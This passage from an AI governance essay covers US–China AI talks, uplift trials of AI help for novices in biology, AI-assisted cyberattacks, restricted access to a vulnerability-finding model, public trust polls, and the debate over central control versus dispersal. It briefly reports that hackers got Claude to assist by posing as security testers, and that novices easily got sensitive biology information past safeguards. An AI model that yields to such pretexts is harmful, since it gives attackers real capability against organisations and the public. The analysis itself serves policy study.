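The White House's September fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), contains the clearest written commitments. The United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

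Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this agreement would work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in writing, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it included no way to check compliance.

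Trump and Xi still disagree publicly about international AI rules. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

China has less computing power and could gain if the United States slowed down, so Xi's appeals are weak evidence that he would let American inspectors into Horinger. Trump's resistance is also what one would expect, since the United States is ahead. A concession that required either government to give something up would be better evidence. The incident channel offers an easy first test, because either government could use it to report an embarrassing failure at one of its own companies before the other found out.

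## What the public does with AI and whom it trusts to oversee it

Treaties and licensing laws restrain governments and companies, but ordinary users can also do harm with AI. Those users are citizens too, and regulators and inspectors act in their name.

### Does AI help novices with dangerous biology?

A model that explains a laboratory technique adds little danger if people can learn it just as well from a search engine. The relevant measure is added risk, or how much more harm people could do with the model than with what they already have. Any study's result therefore depends on what it compares the AI with.

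In the largest trial in a real laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps of building a virus, using one that isn't known to cause disease. The AI group had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' usual safety filters, so the trial is also a rough guide to how much an open model of the same ability would help.

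Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval: 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

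This is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, again comparing AI with the internet alone. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. They beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts also tried, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so people may get more out of the same models with practice. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information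 despite the models' safeguards.

These results are compatible because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. But neither study tested trained scientists who already have the practical skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. There are far fewer of them than novices, but each may be more dangerous.

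Smaller trials have also produced mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts gained no significant advantage, and a later one in which Claude Opus 4 produced an estimated 2.53-fold gain. The later result was one reason Anthropic put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, according to Zhang and colleagues.

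In the earlier example of ten attackers who each have a 1% chance of success, a 1.4-fold increase in each attacker's chance would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from about 10% to 13%. An increase at the top of Hong and colleagues' interval would raise it to 23%. The real effect could lie outside this range, because laboratory exercises differ from real attacks and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the trial.

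Developers of open models sometimes compare a new model with existing ones to judge how much risk it adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and available. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this approach to its open model, Beam, in a trial with 20 participants. People using Beam scored lower than people using Kimi K3, which was already public, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave material help.

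This comparison is fair to the developer, since withholding Beam wouldn't remove Kimi K3 from anyone's computer. But a series of such comparisons can hide a large change. If each of five releases made a novice 20% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single increase would look alarming, but the novice would end up about 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Regulators therefore also need a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

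### Criminals and state hackers

There is evidence that people already use AI for computer crime. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The hackers had got Claude to help by posing as security staff testing defences.

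Hackers have used open models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, to write commands for infected computers. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence.

None of these cases had a comparison group, so they don't show how much AI added. The Chinese and Russian groups could already attack foreign governments without AI, and probably gained speed more than new abilities. The criminal may have gained more, since AI let one person do work that might otherwise have needed a team.

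Counting known cases is also a poor way to compare open and closed models. Anthropic could estimate Claude's share of the work because the hackers were using its service. An attack with an open model leaves the developer no records, so it might never appear in a count of AI misuse. Closed access gave Anthropic a chance to discover and interrupt the attacks with Claude, though it didn't prevent them.

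### Project Glasswing

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the general public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that Mythos Preview helped defenders more than Opus 4.6 did, but the comparison wasn't a controlled trial. The browser had changed, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

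Finding flaws was easier than fixing them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Many reports were recent, and the count probably missed some patches. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Giving everyone the model at that point would have helped attackers look for the same flaws while most were still unpatched.

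Anthropic was therefore choosing which members of the public to trust, and how much access to give them. Ordinary customers got weaker models with safeguards. Security professionals could apply to use those models without some of the safeguards, and Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview itself. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, all of which had to meet its security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The US government soon made a similar choice when it exempted a group of trusted partners from its export controls on Mythos 5.

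One objection is that such access favours incumbents. A large software company that gets the model early can fix its products months before a smaller competitor and advertise them as safer. It can also afford the security staff needed to qualify. Anthropic also benefits, because partners come to depend on its technology. Public bodies may have to bargain for access. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that the terms for the European Union's cybersecurity agency were apparently still under negotiation.

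Anthropic can reply that it chose organisations whose security protects many other people. It estimated that a successful attack on any of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people, and its scans of open-source code help companies outside the programme. This is a good reason to give those organisations access first, but a weaker reason to let one company decide who qualifies and how long everyone else waits. Published criteria, an independent appeal and a date for wider access would answer much of the objection without immediately giving attackers the model.

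### Do people want rules?

Citizens who can't check AI companies themselves have to rely on someone else to do it. Polls about oversight often don't distinguish whether people want rules, whom they trust to apply them, and whether those bodies deserve that trust.

The evidence that Americans want rules is strong. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, while 12% wanted less. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

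It is less clear which rules the public wants. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%, and to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The polls differ in date and wording, but many people who approve of a pause may want strong action and would accept licensing instead.

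### Whom do people trust to apply them?

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted for the research organisation RAND. When asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI, 78% of respondents answered 6 or higher out of 10, and 48% answered 10. Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above".

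"None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among those who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of these people may have distrusted every option, and the survey can't separate the two groups.

People who cared more about oversight were more likely to favour a multinational partnership. Each extra point on the ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing one, rather than "none of the above", by about 23%, and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. Each extra point of worry about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%. A president who stressed the Chinese threat to win support for a treaty might therefore strengthen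 support for a national project instead.

The answers are also hard to apply to a particular treaty. Someone who chose a multinational partnership might have imagined a group of American allies or a body that included China. In Navigator Research's poll, only 21% put an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, among the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, respondents chose international coordination on artificial general intelligence over full American control of the country's AI by only 49% to 41%.

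Support for the US government depends heavily on the question. The highest figure in this table comes from a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll described in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), and the lowest comes from an international comparison in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*. Navigator Research and Gallup found support between the two:

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MediaPost, October 2026 | Voters who want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI | 74% |
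| Gallup | Adults who think the US government should make rules for AI companies | 54% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | People who put a new federal agency among their three most trusted regulators | 33% |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | Americans who trust their government to regulate AI | 31% |

The first two polls asked what the government should do, and the other two asked about trust. People can consistently want an agency to regulate AI while doubting that it will do so well, because the alternative may be worse. Anthropic's own survey found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make key decisions, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. Voters who demand regulation from a government they distrust may be comparing real institutions, as Demsetz recommended.

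Trust still affects which policies people support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults, AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience). On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.09 for governments and 3.42 for companies. With other kinds of trust and people's backgrounds held constant, people who trusted governments more showed more support for slowing AI and for banning its most advanced forms, while people who trusted companies more showed less. But once the analysis included how dangerous people thought AI was, trust in companies no longer predicted support for bans. Perceived danger predicted support for both policies much more strongly than any kind of trust did.

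The result for government partly reflects how the researchers measured trust. Two of their three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which concerns governments' ability more than their honesty. A one-standard-deviation rise on the combined measure was associated with a rise of 0.23 standard deviations in support for slowing AI. When only the trust question was used, the rise was 0.09. People may therefore support a slowdown because they think officials could enforce it, even if they doubt that officials would use the power fairly.

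### Is the trust well placed?

Opinion polls can't show whether a regulator would do its job. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks. India had no general AI law at the time, while Greece was subject to the European Union's AI Act. The gap probably reflects how people feel about their governments in general more than either government's record on AI.

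Americans' distrust is also partly general. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that trust in the US government has been low for decades. The 31% in Stanford HAI's comparison also dates from before the government's 2026 disputes with Anthropic, so it can't reflect them. Distrust formed for other reasons may still be correct, but supporters and opponents of licensing need better evidence than a poll.

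In Navigator Research's survey, 48% of respondents put independent experts from outside the government and the AI industry among their three choices of overseer, more than chose any other group. But somebody has to choose and pay the experts. If the developers do, the experts may be no more independent than Gujarat's auditors were before the experiment. If the government does, people who distrust officials would have to rely on those officials to choose well.

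Voters are the final guardians in Hurwicz's account, but AI is not yet a priority for most of them. Navigator Research found that 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, up from 7% in December 2025. By comparison, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

Voters also need someone better to vote for. In the survey Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. If voters in that last group learned that officials had misused a licensing law, they would have little reason to expect the other party to use it better.

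## Which combinations of trust assumptions are consistent

Few people support only one proposal. Someone might want a pause now and an international laboratory later, or licences for the largest models and open release for the rest. Each proposal has its own trust assumptions, which can contradict those of the others. In the table, "Both" means supporters distrust an actor in one role and rely on it in another, and a dash means little depends on the actor.

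| Proposal | Frontier developers | Own government | Rival states | Chip makers and inspectors | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by treaty | Distrusted | Both | Both | Relied on | Relied on |
| Licensing | Both | Relied on | – | Relied on | Both |
| Compute monitoring | Distrusted | Relied on | Distrusted | Relied on | – |
| Single national project | Both | Relied on | Distrusted | Relied on | Distrusted |
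| Open release | Both | Both | Relied on | – | Relied on |

Licensing officials distrust developers' judgement but rely on them to explain their models. A treaty relies on whistleblowers among the public. Open release relies on a rival state because most of the strongest open models come from China.

All five proposals distrust developers at least partly, and all five rely on one's own government for something. Even Howard, who wants to keep officials away from models, relies on officials to secure the machines that print DNA. The US government's record therefore matters for every proposal, although securing DNA printers requires much less of officials than running the only superintelligence.

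Someone can consistently distrust an actor and still rely on it. A trust assumption is about how an actor will behave under particular rules, so two assumptions conflict only if they require the same people to behave differently in similar circumstances. Anyone who combines two conflicting assumptions has to add a premise that explains what changes between the two cases.

### A pause followed by a single project

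Supporters of a pause think governments would race to superintelligence despite the danger. If a single project follows the pause, the same governments get a monopoly on superintelligence.

The plan is consistent if rivalry makes governments reckless and they would be careful without a competitor. This premise respects behavioural symmetry because the governments' motives stay the same and only their situation changes. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis rely on a similar premise in their plan for a multinational consortium.

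A rival may tempt a government to cut corners, but it also stops that government from using AI to dominate others. A single project removes this check, so the plan must also assume that the project's members could still restrain each other once they had superintelligence. Forethought's weighted votes and temporary rules are meant to ensure this, though the members might be unable to enforce them.

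Supporters could reply that a successful pause would show that the governments deserved trust. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the governments are restrained enough to run a monopoly well. If restrained governments would keep a ten-year pause 80% of the time, and reckless ones 20% of the time, a pause that lasted ten years would raise that chance to 63%. But if good inspections made reckless governments keep the pause 60% of the time, the chance would rise only to 36%. Better inspections therefore make a successful pause weaker evidence of how the governments would behave without inspections, and a monopolist would have no equally strong rival to inspect it.

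Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, writes in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) that the vast majority of the "theories of victory" she has heard involve a single project building AGI. She says people usually leave what happens afterwards as a problem to solve later.

### Opposing surveillance but supporting chip shut-off

Someone who objects to governments watching their citizens may still want a way to switch off the world's AI chips. These views can be consistent if data-centre chips are industrial equipment that governments can control without watching people. This is roughly true while dangerous training needs thousands of chips. If better algorithms let a few desktop computers do the same work, officials would have to control what people do at home or leave those computers uncontrolled.

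Another premise is that nobody could use the switch alone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a surveillance system with "structured transparency", which would run only if several independent parties agreed and would show officials only the information they legitimately needed. Buterin relies on three signers to support a similar premise for chips.

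However, a single party's refusal stops the surveillance in Bostrom's system but stops the chips in Buterin's. Someone who mainly fears official power should therefore want the reverse of Buterin's rule, so that several bodies have to agree before anyone can halt the chips.

### Opposing corporate power but relying on corporate releases

Someone who thinks AI companies have too much power may hope that open weights will limit it, even though companies supply the weights. These two views are consistent for models already published if the company can't take them back, since its later motives then matter less. For future models, they are consistent only if some company will always find it worthwhile to publish a good one.

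Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that openness also served Meta's business, but Meta has since kept its best model closed. In the comments on his *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), the AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly suggests that Elon Musk may support decentralisation only until he can centralise power himself. Ngo adds that this is probably too cynical, because part of Musk sincerely believes in decentralisation.

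Having several publishers makes the premise more plausible. If four developers each had an independent 70% chance of publishing a strong model next year, the chance that at least one did would be over 99%. But Moonshot and Z.ai are both subject to Beijing's export rules, and every developer has a reason to stop if its models become very dangerous or very profitable. If there were also a 30% chance of a single event stopping all four, the chance that at least one published would fall to about 70%.

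### Anarchy and concentrated power

Ngo describes a disagreement behind many of these choices. Some people mainly fear anarchy, in which AI lets a few terrorists or careless companies do enormous damage, so they want central control. Others fear concentrated power, in which a few officials, companies or AI systems control everyone else, so they want to disperse AI widely. *Buck's Shortform* similarly argues that "AI misuse" covers two threats that need different remedies: weak actors gaining destructive abilities that defenders can't match, and powerful actors gaining still more power over others.

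In his 2024 talk, Ngo associated central control with Democrats and East Coast elites, and dispersed control with Republicans and West Coast elites. The events of 2026 fit this pattern poorly. A Republican administration blacklisted Anthropic and forced it to switch off two models, while Senator Sanders attacked the concentration of power in AI companies.

The disagreement is hard to settle because a remedy for one fear can make the other worse. A regulator strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists can also punish critics, while openly released weights can be downloaded by terrorists and can't be withdrawn. Ngo, who leans towards the fear of concentrated power, points to the US Constitution as an attempt to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. He thinks an agency with a simple veto over AI models would not be enough, and wants AI regulation to have checks and balances as robust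 as the Constitution's, though he doesn't yet have a design for them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom gives the strongest argument for central control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. The urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

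His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals from carrying out terrible crimes.
- Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
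- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

Ordinary precautions might not be enough, because other scientists would rediscover a secret, the materials might be everywhere, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group, or over 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and police stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would still be destroyed.

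He therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of global output. The system still wouldn't stop states from using a weapon that favoured whoever struck first, so the world would also need an institution strong enough to restrain them.

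Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question and doesn't judge whether the benefits of these remedies would outweigh their drawbacks. He warns that even a surveillance system kept on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later leader could switch it on. If a harmful ideology took over a world government, its leaders might never let anyone try an alternative. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises his plan, but a commenter on that essay defends him, saying he is well aware of these dangers.

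*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If one person in a billion did, there would be about eight, and good police might be able to handle them. The case for watching everyone therefore depends heavily on how many such people there are, which nobody knows.

Bostrom's point about varied motives also applies to the people who would run the surveillance. He would have AI and human overseers monitor the officers, but somebody would have to control the overseers. He shows why a vulnerable world might need such a system, but not that anyone could run it safely.

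### The case for dispersal

Toner takes her terms from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts dynamism, a world of constant discovery and competition, with stasis, a preference for stability and control. Toner doesn't think AI safety is inherently "stasist", but she applies the word to licensing, to keeping dangerous AI in few hands, and to the assumption that fewer leading projects are better.

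She replies to Bostrom that if black balls exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway. She thinks many dangerous technologies are more likely to be dark grey, with risks that depend on how society handles them. Treating them all as black would bring the drawbacks of central control where milder measures might work. She doesn't dismiss the fear of anarchy, because she accepts that catastrophic misuse or an AI takeover would also end dynamism. But she argues that "if we handle them by massively concentrating power, we haven't succeeded".

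Toner supports transparency, whistleblower protections, outside audits and open models. But she also wants some "precautionary friction" before developers openly release frontier models, so her position still needs a gatekeeper to impose that friction.

In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a well-meaning AI. He points out that the Soviet spies of the McCarthy era were real, as were the terrorists the NSA faced when Edward Snowden worked there, but he thinks in hindsight that the loss of liberty wasn't worth it. He also doubts that centralised means can produce a decentralised future, since bloody revolutions often lead to authoritarian regimes. If he is right, a single project is unlikely to hand over its power when its temporary rules expire.

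Barak wrote the essay after a discussion with OpenAI's Sam Altman, though he says the views are his own. His precedents are good evidence that officials use real threats to justify excessive powers. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the United States could survive some spying and terrorism, while Bostrom worries about attacks that civilisation might not survive.

Dispersal won't happen by itself either. Barak notes that more powerful AI needs ever larger data centres, which few organisations can afford. Leicht adds in *The New AI Policy Frontier* that companies have strong incentives to build systems that replace people instead of assisting them, and that governments don't want to give up control they might never regain. He is sympathetic to decentralised proposals but thinks they must explain why a rival that centralised its AI wouldn't win. Supporters of dispersal may therefore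 have to rely on a government, the kind of power they fear, to push against the market.

### Does the AI safety movement seek power?

The table leaves out the people who write the proposals. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Ngo argues that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. His examples include raising money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and trying to keep model weights from the public.

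Ngo thinks the AI safety movement seeks more power than most advocacy groups do, because its members focus on results, feel great urgency and concentrate on elites. He accepts that every movement needs some power, and he isn't accusing anyone of selfishness. But outsiders can't easily tell good motives from bad, so they resist anyone who seems to be gaining power. He recommends informing the public, building institutions that stop power from concentrating, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI.

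Commenters pointed out that Ngo then worked at OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than the people trying to restrain it. Ngo had written that society already expected companies to seek power. Another commenter thought his comparison with other advocacy groups was based on impressions, and named the Sierra Club and the Fabian Society as movements that might seek as much power.

A third objection was that asking a government to act is different from seizing power oneself. The distinction is fair, but Ngo, replying to a related point, said that most proposals for safety regulation would make AI safety people the judges of which models to allow. A later review of the post argued that he had underestimated how hard it would be to keep a prominent political issue from becoming polarised. In a separate discussion, Levine rejects the idea that safety advocates created their own enemies by seeking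 influence, because he thinks it wrongly treats unregulated industry as the natural order.

Advocates can test their proposals by imagining their opponents in charge. Someone who would accept a licensing office run by a safety researcher, but not one run by David Sacks, trusts the person more than the institution.

### Building capacity now and deferring coercion

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, try to avoid choosing between the two fears too early. They want governments to prepare to regulate AI without yet imposing heavy rules such as strict licensing or development bans. Companies would report on their models, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and governments would hire more experts, test models and help companies guard their weights. They would spend almost unlimited public money on these preparations because AI might change society as much as the Industrial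 Revolution did.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They think the government abused its existing powers in its dispute with Anthropic, but that officials might need to do the same things quickly in a real emergency. They mostly want abilities that help a government protect people without making it much better at threatening them. Bostrom considers a riskier kind of preparation, in which a government builds the whole surveillance system in advance but doesn't fully use it.

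Testing models is a good example of such an ability, but it can do harm. The NSA reportedly examines unreleased models already, and the administration has held some back. Officials can still use old laws or informal pressure even if a new coercive power is deferred, and better information may make that pressure more effective. Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, but in the Anthropic dispute the president himself ordered agencies to stop using the company's products.

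Waiting for clear proof of danger is also risky, because Congress may then act too late or grant sweeping powers in a panic. Bostrom warns that a new threat might leave only hours or days to respond, and Winter and Bullock themselves note that only 27 bills became law in 2023.

The inequality for judging oversight shows what deferral has to achieve. In the original example, an enforcer that prevented half of dangerous failures, and had a 20% chance of abusing its power, did 0.5 more good than harm. Suppose that preparation lets a later enforcer prevent 80% of the failures that happen after it gets its powers, and let s be the share of the danger that comes that late. With the other numbers unchanged, its net benefit is

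8s − 4.5

Waiting is then better than acting now only if more than 62.5% of the danger comes after the powers are ready. If preparation also halved the chance of abuse, this threshold would fall to 37.5%. But hiring engineers makes a government more competent without making it more honest, so reaching the lower threshold would also require better courts, elections or legal limits.

So deferral only delays the trust problem, but legislators can use the delay to write those limits before an emergency. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Someone still has to decide whether it has occurred, so the event should be observable, as LawAI recommends for incident reports.
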